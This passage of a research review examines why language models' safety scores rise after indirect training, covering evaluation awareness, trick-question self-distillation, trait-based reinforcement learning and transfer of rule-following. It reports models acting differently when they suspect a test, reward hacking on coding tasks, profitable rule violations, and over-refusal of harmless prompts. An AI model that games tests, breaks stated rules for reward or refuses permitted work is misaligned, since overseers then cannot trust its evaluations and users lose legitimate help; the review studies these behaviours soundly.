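The documents may instead have made the models more cautious in general. Two of the seven traits are harmful requests and ethical dilemmas, so roughly 30 million tokens cover those subjects. Text about why testers use a request probably also explains why the request is harmful and what a good response would be. A model that learned this would be safer in ordinary use too, and its higher score would at least partly reflect that.

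*Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that training on documents about harm can have a broad effect. The researchers used pretrained models to write documents about harmful and ordinary requests, setting out the goal of each request, the relevant facts and the possible consequences of answering. They then trained the same models on about 200 million tokens of these documents, worked reasoning and answers. The average success rate of harmful requests fell from 34.1% to 6.6% for Qwen3-4B and from 25.4% to 4.9% for Qwen3-8B, and general ability rose. The safety gain largely persisted after further training without safety data.

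This only partly supports the caution explanation. Zhao and colleagues built their data from actual prompts with safety labels and reference answers, which teaches far more directly than a description of how tests work. They measured safety on public benchmarks, so their models might also have learned to recognise that kind of prompt.

Nemotron's extra refusals of harmless prompts on OR-Bench could reflect general caution or caution only when it suspects a test. OR-Bench is itself a test, so either kind of caution would lead to more refusals.

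### Matched prompts would separate the explanations

The most direct experiment would put the same harmful requests in two forms. One form would look like a test, with placeholders and an implausible set-up, and the other would look like a message from a real user, with consistent details and an ordinary reason for writing. Both the model trained on trait documents and a control model would answer both forms. The explanations predict different refusal rates, as in this invented example:

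| Model | Looks like a test | Looks like ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 40% | 40% |
| Trait documents, if the model recognises tests | 60% | 40% |
| Trait documents, if the model is more cautious in general | 60% | 60% |

The quantity to look at is how much larger the gain is on test-like prompts,

$$(T_{\text{test}} - C_{\text{test}}) - (T_{\text{ordinary}} - C_{\text{ordinary}}),$$

where $T$ is the trained model's refusal rate and $C$ the control's. It is 20 points if the model recognises tests and 0 if it is more cautious in general. With 400 independent prompts for each of the four rates, the standard error is about 5 points when the rates are near 50%. People would also have to check that the rewording leaves each request equally harmful.

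The two versions of Triggers allow a rough comparison. If we treat the hypothetical prompts as more test-like and use the original models as controls, the result is +8 points for Nemotron, 0 for Qwen3 and −5 for GLM. These results don't favour either explanation, and a model might also recognise the realistic prompts as a test.

In another experiment, Deckenbach and colleagues could train a model only on the documents about verifiable structure, placeholders and inconsistent environments, which are unlikely to contain much about harm. If its safety scores still rose, general caution would be a poor explanation. They could also train a model on documents about harmful requests and dilemmas, with no mention of testing.

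Nobody seems to have run either experiment on models trained on trait documents. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, testing 35 ordinary open models on 200 HarmBench prompts. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original prompts, 13.2% when a note said a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when the note said the situation was real. If caution came only from recognising a test, calling the situation real shouldn't have lowered compliance. Perhaps any mention of consequences makes these models more careful, or perhaps they treat a claim that the situation is real as a sign of a test.

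In *WARP*, a study of AI agents that use a web browser, a note that named an evaluation lowered the success rate of attacks by 10.9 points, while a control note of the same length that didn't mention one had no such effect. *Value Leakage* (2026) also found that telling models they were being tested greatly reduced the influence of their own values on their answers.

But recognising a test doesn't always make a model safer. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, strengthened or weakened models' internal signal that they were being tested, and found that compliance with harmful requests changed in different directions in different models. Heidari and colleagues describe the wider evidence as mixed. Some experiments that added or removed statements about being tested found more refusals or fewer covert actions with the statements present, while others found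 little effect.

### A regularity shared by the whole test

A surface cue in a pairwise test helps a model tell the chosen response from the rejected one. The traits that Deckenbach and colleagues describe can belong to every item in a test. If $A$ is the attribute of looking like a test and every item has it, then within the test

$$P(Y=y \mid A=a) = P(Y=y)$$

for every label $y$. By Ravuru and Srivastava's definition, the attribute isn't an artifact of the test. A partial-input baseline can't find it and adversarial filtering can't remove it, because within the test it predicts nothing. The attribute becomes informative only when we compare tests with ordinary use, where caution is right less often.

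*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows how easily a classifier can rely on the format of a test. Devbunova trained a classifier on Llama 3.1 8B's activations to tell benchmark questions from ordinary chat requests. When she rewrote ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions or structured problems, it classified 94.5% of them as tests. It missed all the test items in conversational form, and a more formal tone made almost no difference. A second classifier, trained on tests and ordinary requests in both formats, classified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests as tests. Devbunova concludes that this classifier had learned the purpose of a prompt, but it might only have learned to recognise which dataset each prompt came from. Neither classifier flagged any harmful requests from two safety benchmarks as tests.

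Knowing a test's design also differs from having seen its items, which Wu and colleagues found for Qwen and competition mathematics. The table compares both with a surface cue in the pairs:

| Check | Leaked items | Leaked design | Surface cue in the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the training text for the test items | Finds them | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |
| Write new items in the same way | Gain vanishes | Gain holds | Gain holds |
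| Balance or reverse the cue between the two responses | May not matter if the model remembers the original items | Gain may hold | Gain vanishes |
| Put new requests in ordinary form | Gain vanishes | Gain vanishes | Gain holds if the cue is still there |

Knowledge of test design is unlikely to explain the mathematics-trained reward model's safety gain, because mathematics web pages contain many exam questions but probably few descriptions of safety tests.

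Deckenbach and colleagues recommend making tests look more like ordinary use and keeping descriptions of the planned tests out of training data. The first recommendation makes sense whichever explanation is right. But if the descriptions teach general caution, removing them might make a model less safe in ordinary use even though its test scores would still seem valid. Comparing how models trained with and without these descriptions respond to everyday requests would show whether this happens.

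## Training on trick questions and on good conduct in one domain

Training on trick questions and training on health conversations have each raised safety scores, though neither kind of data probably contains much about how safety tests work. In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 72,000 trick questions, very few of them about safety, and the models then gave fewer harmful answers to disguised requests. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (OpenAI, June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded good conduct in health conversations and found that conduct also improved in coding and other areas. These are among the strongest recent claims of real transfer.

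### A forum of trick questions

Wang and colleagues took their questions from Ruozhiba, a Chinese forum for absurd questions and logical traps. In one post, a user asks whether seven in ten people must be water in disguise, since the human body is 70% water.

Data from the forum had produced a surprising result before. In *COIG-CQIA*, Liang, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-7B separately on about a dozen kinds of Chinese data and had GPT-4o grade its answers to a range of tasks. Training on 240 Ruozhiba items gave an average score of 83.5. The next best source gave 72.8, and 8,837 items from a general question-and-answer site gave 63.7. Liang and colleagues suggested that the trick questions had trained the model's reasoning.

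Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from "Silly" Questions Improves Large Language Models, But Only Slightly*, found a much smaller gain. They had GPT-4 work out eight rules behind the Ruozhiba forum's questions and use them to rewrite about 13,000 exam-style questions without changing the answers. Llama 3 8B scored 66.28% on MMLU after training on the best rewritten set and 66.27% after training on the original questions. They suspect that the grader inflated the earlier result, because Ruozhiba was the only source whose answers GPT had helped write, and a GPT model graded the tests. But they concede that GPT-4's rewrites mostly changed the style, so the new questions may have lost whatever made the forum useful.

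### Learning from a copy that has the answer

Wang and colleagues argue that models are prone to "routine compliance", or following a familiar pattern without checking that it fits. If a user asks whether to drive or walk to a car wash 50 metres away, a model may recommend walking because the distance is short, although the car has to be there to be washed. A disguised harmful request could succeed in the same way if the model responds to the innocent wording and misses the harmful aim. Practice at spotting traps might therefore improve safety.

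Their training method is called on-policy self-distillation:

1. Make two copies of a model, a student that will learn and a teacher that stays fixed.
2. Give the student a trick question and let it write an answer.
3. Give the teacher the same question with a note that explains the trap and the right answer.
4. At each token of the student's answer, compare the probabilities that the two copies give to the possible next tokens, and move the student's towards the teacher's.

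If $p_t$ is the student's set of probabilities at token $t$ and $q_t$ the teacher's, the loss for an answer is

$$\sum_t \tfrac{1}{2}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, p_t) + D_{\text{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t)\big],$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. The student gets corrections on its own mistakes, without a reward and without a fixed answer to copy.

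Much of the information in this "self-distillation" comes from outside the model being trained. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote the reference answers, and 97% of the teacher's notes contain one in full.

### A limit on the effect of a disguise

Wang and colleagues also work out when this training should carry over to safety. They split a prompt into its meaning $z$ and its wording $n$, and assume that the model's internal representation of it is roughly

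$$h = Wz + Vn.$$

A disguise changes the wording by some amount $\delta$ and leaves the meaning alone, so it moves the representation by $V\delta$. A model that ignores misleading wording has a $V$ that makes this movement small. Trick questions can teach this only for the kinds of wording that vary among the trick questions themselves. The result is a ceiling on $D$, the average distance that a disguise moves the representation:

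$$D \le \rho\left[\frac{\cos\alpha}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{E}{\mu}} + L\sin\alpha\right].$$

- $\rho$ is the typical size of the change in wording.
- $\alpha$ measures overlap. It is 0° if the trick questions varied in all the ways the disguise does and 90° if they varied in none of them.
- $E$ is the error left after training in recovering the meaning of trick questions.
- $\kappa$ is larger if the trick questions' wording varied widely in every direction they covered, and $\mu$ is larger if their meaning did.
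- $L$ is the model's sensitivity to kinds of wording that the trick questions didn't cover.

Suppose $\rho$ and $L$ are both 1 and training has brought $\sqrt{E/\mu}/\kappa$ down to 0.1. The ceiling is 0.1 with full overlap and 1 with none. At 30°, three quarters of the squared change in wording lies in directions the trick questions covered. The ceiling is still $0.087 + 0.5 = 0.59$, so a fairly small gap in coverage removes much of the protection.

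When the overlap is low, the training may still work, but this argument no longer guarantees it. Wang and colleagues didn't estimate the overlap or the other quantities, and they treat the result as a qualitative explanation. If the explanation is right, the gains should be largest for disguises whose wording varies in the same ways as the trick questions, and someone could test this.

Ignoring the disguise also helps only if the model would handle the plain request properly. Let $M$ be the margin by which the model's decision on the plain request is right, $\gamma$ any positive threshold, and $B$ the strength with which the decision depends on the representation. Then

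$$P(\text{wrong on the disguised request}) \le P(M \le \gamma) + \frac{B}{\gamma}D.$$

Trick questions may lower $D$, but they aren't meant to teach a model what to refuse. To teach that, Wang and colleagues added a second stage of training on about 2,500 harmful requests and as many sensitive but harmless ones, none of them disguised.

### Results before and after safety training

The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on three tests. Strata-Sword has 200 plain and 500 disguised requests, WildJailbreak has 2,000 disguised requests, and SafeDialBench has about 4,000 multi-turn conversations. The safety classifier Qwen3Guard labelled the answers, and those labelled "controversial" also count as harmful. The last column shows refusals of XSTest's 250 safe prompts.

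| Model and training | Strata-Sword | WildJailbreak | SafeDialBench | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B** | 59.4 | 83 | 56 | 4.8 |
| Trick questions | 50.0 | 72 | 55 | 4.4 |
| Safety training | 37.8 | 83 | 52 | 7.6 |
| Trick questions, then safety | 25.2 | 73 | 46 | 8.4 |
| **Qwen3-4B** | 38.4 | 82 | 63 | 4.0 |
| Trick questions | 39.6 | 64 | 58 | 2.0 |
| Safety training | 30.0 | 74 | 56 | 7.0 |
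| Trick questions, then safety | 19.8 | 53 | 50 | 9.0 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | 34.3 | 77 | 65 | 4.0 |
| Trick questions | 30.5 | 47 | 59 | 2.0 |
| Safety training | 23.3 | 65 | 59 | 6.0 |
| Trick questions, then safety | 14.2 | 41 | 50 | 8.0 |

Before any safety training, harmful answers fell in eight of the nine comparisons, by 9.2 points on average. They rose by 1.2 points for Qwen3-4B on Strata-Sword. The standard error of a difference on that test is about 2.6 points, so both this rise and Qwen3-8B's fall of 3.8 points could be due to chance. The falls of 11 to 30 points on WildJailbreak are much too large to be explained by the choice of prompts, but each comes from a single training run.

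At this stage, all three models refused slightly fewer safe prompts, so they hadn't simply become more ready to refuse. Nemotron had, after training on documents about test design.

After safety training, the models first trained on trick questions gave fewer harmful answers than models with safety training alone in all nine comparisons, by 12.0 points on average. But they also refused 0.8 to 2 points more of the safe prompts, a difference of at most five prompts.

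Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with SInternal, a more elaborate safety method that trains a model to check answers and then rewards it for safe ones. Starting with trick questions lowered the average rate of harmful answers from 17.4% to 15.1%. All of that drop came from the DeepSeek model, while the average across the six comparisons on the two Qwen models rose by 0.4 points. Several of the Qwen rates were already below 8% and had little room to fall, but Qwen3-4B's rate on SafeDialBench rose from 17.4% to 23.9%.

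### Seeing the aim or explaining the catch

If trick questions teach models to look past misleading wording, training on them should help models work out what a disguised request is asking for. Wang and colleagues had another language model read the reasoning behind answers to disguised Strata-Sword prompts, without telling it which training each model had received. Among models with safety training, starting with trick questions changed the share of reasoning traces that identified the request correctly by only −1.9, +0.9 and +1.1 points. The share in which the model then followed a safety rule before any harmful planning rose by 14 to 16 points.

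The models therefore seem to have become better at acting on a danger they could already recognise. That improvement is worthwhile, and Wang and colleagues predicted it, but it is little evidence that the models now understand disguised requests better.

One of their examples suggests another explanation. A series of questions asks for help making invented stories believable. The original Qwen3-4B invents several stories, while the version trained on trick questions points out that the questions are about lying convincingly and doesn't write any. The right response to a trick question is similar: it explains the catch instead of doing what the question asks. A model with this habit would give fewer harmful answers to elaborate prompts, but it might also fail to carry out elaborate harmless ones.

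XSTest wouldn't detect that habit because its prompts are short and plain. A better check would put harmless requests in the same disguises and count how often each model does the task. WildJailbreak has harmless test prompts, but Wang and colleagues used them only to monitor the SInternal training.

### The missing control runs

Wang and colleagues classify 681 of the 72,000 questions (0.95%) as safety-related, and others may touch on sensitive subjects. That share is small, but 681 examples could matter, because their whole safety stage uses only about 5,100. They never repeated the training without those questions. However, they removed some questions that had drawn flat refusals from models, which makes it less likely that training on the data directly taught the model to refuse.

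They also changed the data and the training method at the same time. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares two methods using safety prompts from the same source. Correcting a model's answers as it wrote them preserved its reasoning better than training it to imitate stored answers, so the method can matter even when the prompt source doesn't change.

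The most useful control would apply self-distillation to 72,000 ordinary questions, with notes by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If harmful answers fell just as much, the drop would not depend on the questions being tricks. The appendices include neither this run nor one that trains on the trick questions with a different method. They include a check for leaked test items, which found none of the safety-training prompts word for word in the three tests.

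### Rewarding good conduct in health

Jagadeesh and colleagues directly rewarded the behaviour they wanted. They listed fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks, and had a language model write conversations that call for each trait in twelve fields. In one conversation, a user can't find a medical study that the chatbot cited earlier and asks whether it is real. A good answer withdraws the claim. These conversations made up 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run, and the rest was standard. The baseline run used the same amount of computing but only standard data.

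The trait-trained model scored higher than the baseline on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The evaluations covered deception, health advice, harmful requests and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. After a correction for multiple testing, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

In another run, the added conversations were all about health. That model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, by 11.3 points on average. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks was 0.400, compared with 0.136 for the baseline. Trait training without any health or science conversations also improved scores on health evaluations.

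Training on good conduct in health is related to good conduct in coding, even though the subjects differ. Admitting that a medical study can't be found and admitting that a program doesn't work both take honesty, which the training rewarded. The experiment is good evidence that a trait can carry over to new subjects, but no evidence that training with no bearing on conduct, such as reading mathematics pages, makes a model safer.

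One control run used the same trait conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions. It did not significantly improve scores on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas rewarding the traits significantly improved scores on seven. The reward must therefore have mattered, not just the conversations.

### What 44 out of 53 is worth

The 53 evaluations aren't independent. Several test honesty and several test reward hacking, so a training run that happens to produce a slightly more honest model will do better on a whole group of them. The probability that 44 or more would rise by chance is therefore higher than the roughly 1 in 1.6 million it would be if each were independently as likely to rise as to fall.

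If $r$ is the average correlation between any two evaluations' chances of rising together, $n$ evaluations carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. With $n = 53$ and $r = 0.1$, that is 8.5. The probability of 44 or more rises by luck then goes up to about 3%.

The true value of $r$ is unknown because estimating it would take repeated runs of the same training. But Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.107 between scores on 33 evaluations across 13 OpenAI models, so 0.1 isn't an extreme assumption. Large overlap is common in collections of benchmarks. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), once 12 of 54 benchmarks had been chosen, every remaining one had a correlation of at least 0.7 with one of those 12. *BenchScope* (2026) raises the same problem with claims that a model excels on six benchmarks when four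 of them reflect one factor.

Jagadeesh and colleagues see the correlations as support for their theory that a few broad tendencies underlie many kinds of good conduct. If the theory is right, changing one tendency should raise many scores at once. But the 44 gains would then mostly be repeated measurements of the same few changes.

The significance tests on single evaluations don't solve this problem, because they account for chance variation in the test items but not in the training run. The trait-trained model also scored 7.1 points higher than the baseline on a software-engineering test and 4.7 points higher on graduate-level science questions. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite these results to show that trait training doesn't reduce ability, but it isn't obvious why conversations about honesty and caution should improve software repair. The gap may partly reflect ordinary variation between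 runs, or a general improvement that also raised some of the alignment scores.

The pattern across runs is more convincing than the count. Scores rose in all three runs with trait rewards, whether the conversations covered every field, only health, or every field except health and science. They didn't rise significantly with the helpfulness reward.

### Refusals and real conversations

The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment evaluations, up from 13.2% for the baseline. Its refusal rate in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. To see whether the extra refusals explained the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared scores on prompts that neither model refused. The trait-trained model did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

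Seven of those 20 evaluations test the traits the model was trained on. On the other 13, the average gain is 0.061. The gain is 0.002 on a test of scheming and −0.003 on a test of deception in the model's reasoning, so any improvement on those two must come almost entirely from prompts that at least one of the models refused. Refusing those prompts may have been right, in which case the improvement is real, but it isn't evidence that the model answers more honestly.

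Another possible explanation is that the models recognize when they are being tested. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use data from real users. Scores improved on 14 of those 16, but the average gain was only 3.6 points, compared with about 11.5 on the other 37.

### Resistance to harmful training

Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained models to give bad medical advice. This training tends to make a model behave worse in other areas too. The table shows how far scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

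| Evaluation | Model without reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's Model Spec | −0.27 | −0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread much less in the trait-trained one. Shallow habits that help on tests would probably have worn off under further training, so this result is evidence of a deeper change, which ordinary test scores can't provide. But it doesn't show that the traits gave the protection, because the comparison model had no reinforcement learning at all. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of standard reinforcement learning might protect a model just as well.

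Their experiment with harmful instructions is a fairer comparison because it uses the equal-compute baseline. When the models were prompted to give poor medical guidance, the baseline's average over five health and mental health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Prompting them to give careful guidance raised both averages by about 0.09, so the trait-trained model hadn't just become less responsive to instructions. However, all five evaluations are in fields that its training covered, so the experiment is evidence that the model resists harmful instructions in those fields, but not that this resistance transfers to others.

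### Safety learned on one task and tested on another

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) tested transfer between tasks in which breaking a stated rule earns a higher reward than any honest strategy. One version of Qwen3.5-4B learned to repair software and publish valid test reports, with a penalty for any violation. Another learned the same task without the penalty. Both then had to allocate resources without exceeding a set limit, a task neither had trained on. The version trained without the penalty committed profitable violations in 45.2% of attempts (28 of 62), compared with 27.4% (17 of 62) for the version trained with it.

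The original model, before either kind of training, had 20 such violations in 62 attempts. Most of the gap therefore exists because training without a penalty taught the model bad habits. Counting violations of every kind, the penalty-trained model had as many as the original, 39 in 62. On this evidence, the penalty prevented training on one task from making the model worse at another, but didn't make it clearly safer than the original.

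### What each study held out

A test can differ from the training in topic, wording, task or grading method, and each difference rules out a different shortcut.

| | Trick questions | Health conversations | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | New, apart from at least 681 questions | New | New |
| Wording | New, but with an unknown amount of overlap | New | New, though generated in a similar way |
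| Task | New: handling harmful requests instead of explaining a catch | New in part: some tests involve coding or tools | New, but still work with tools under stated rules |
| Grader | No grader in training, a safety classifier in the tests | New criteria | New checks, also carried out by a program |
| Behaviour the training encouraged | Spotting traps | The traits that many of the tests measure | Obeying stated rules, as in the test |

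Higher scores on a new topic show that the model has learned more than facts about the old one, but they could still come from a habit such as adding caveats, which can raise scores on any subject. New wording makes it harder for the model to succeed by recognising phrases. A new grader matters when the model may have learned what the old grader scores highly, as is suspected of the first Ruozhiba result. Wang and colleagues' main experiment avoids that problem, but their SInternal runs don't, because Qwen3Guard both rewarded the models in training and graded them in the tests.

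The trick questions are closest of the three to mathematics web pages, since their main purpose has nothing to do with safe conduct. They also have the weakest controls. Jagadeesh and colleagues used much better controls but rewarded the conduct they later measured. Shen's programs check what a model did, so a change of tone can't affect their results, but the training and the test both concern obeying an explicit rule.

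Wang and colleagues' experiment would be the most valuable to extend. Someone could train one model on the trick questions, leaving out the safety-related ones, and train another on ordinary questions by the same method. They could then give both models the same disguised requests, half of them harmless, and have people judge the answers.
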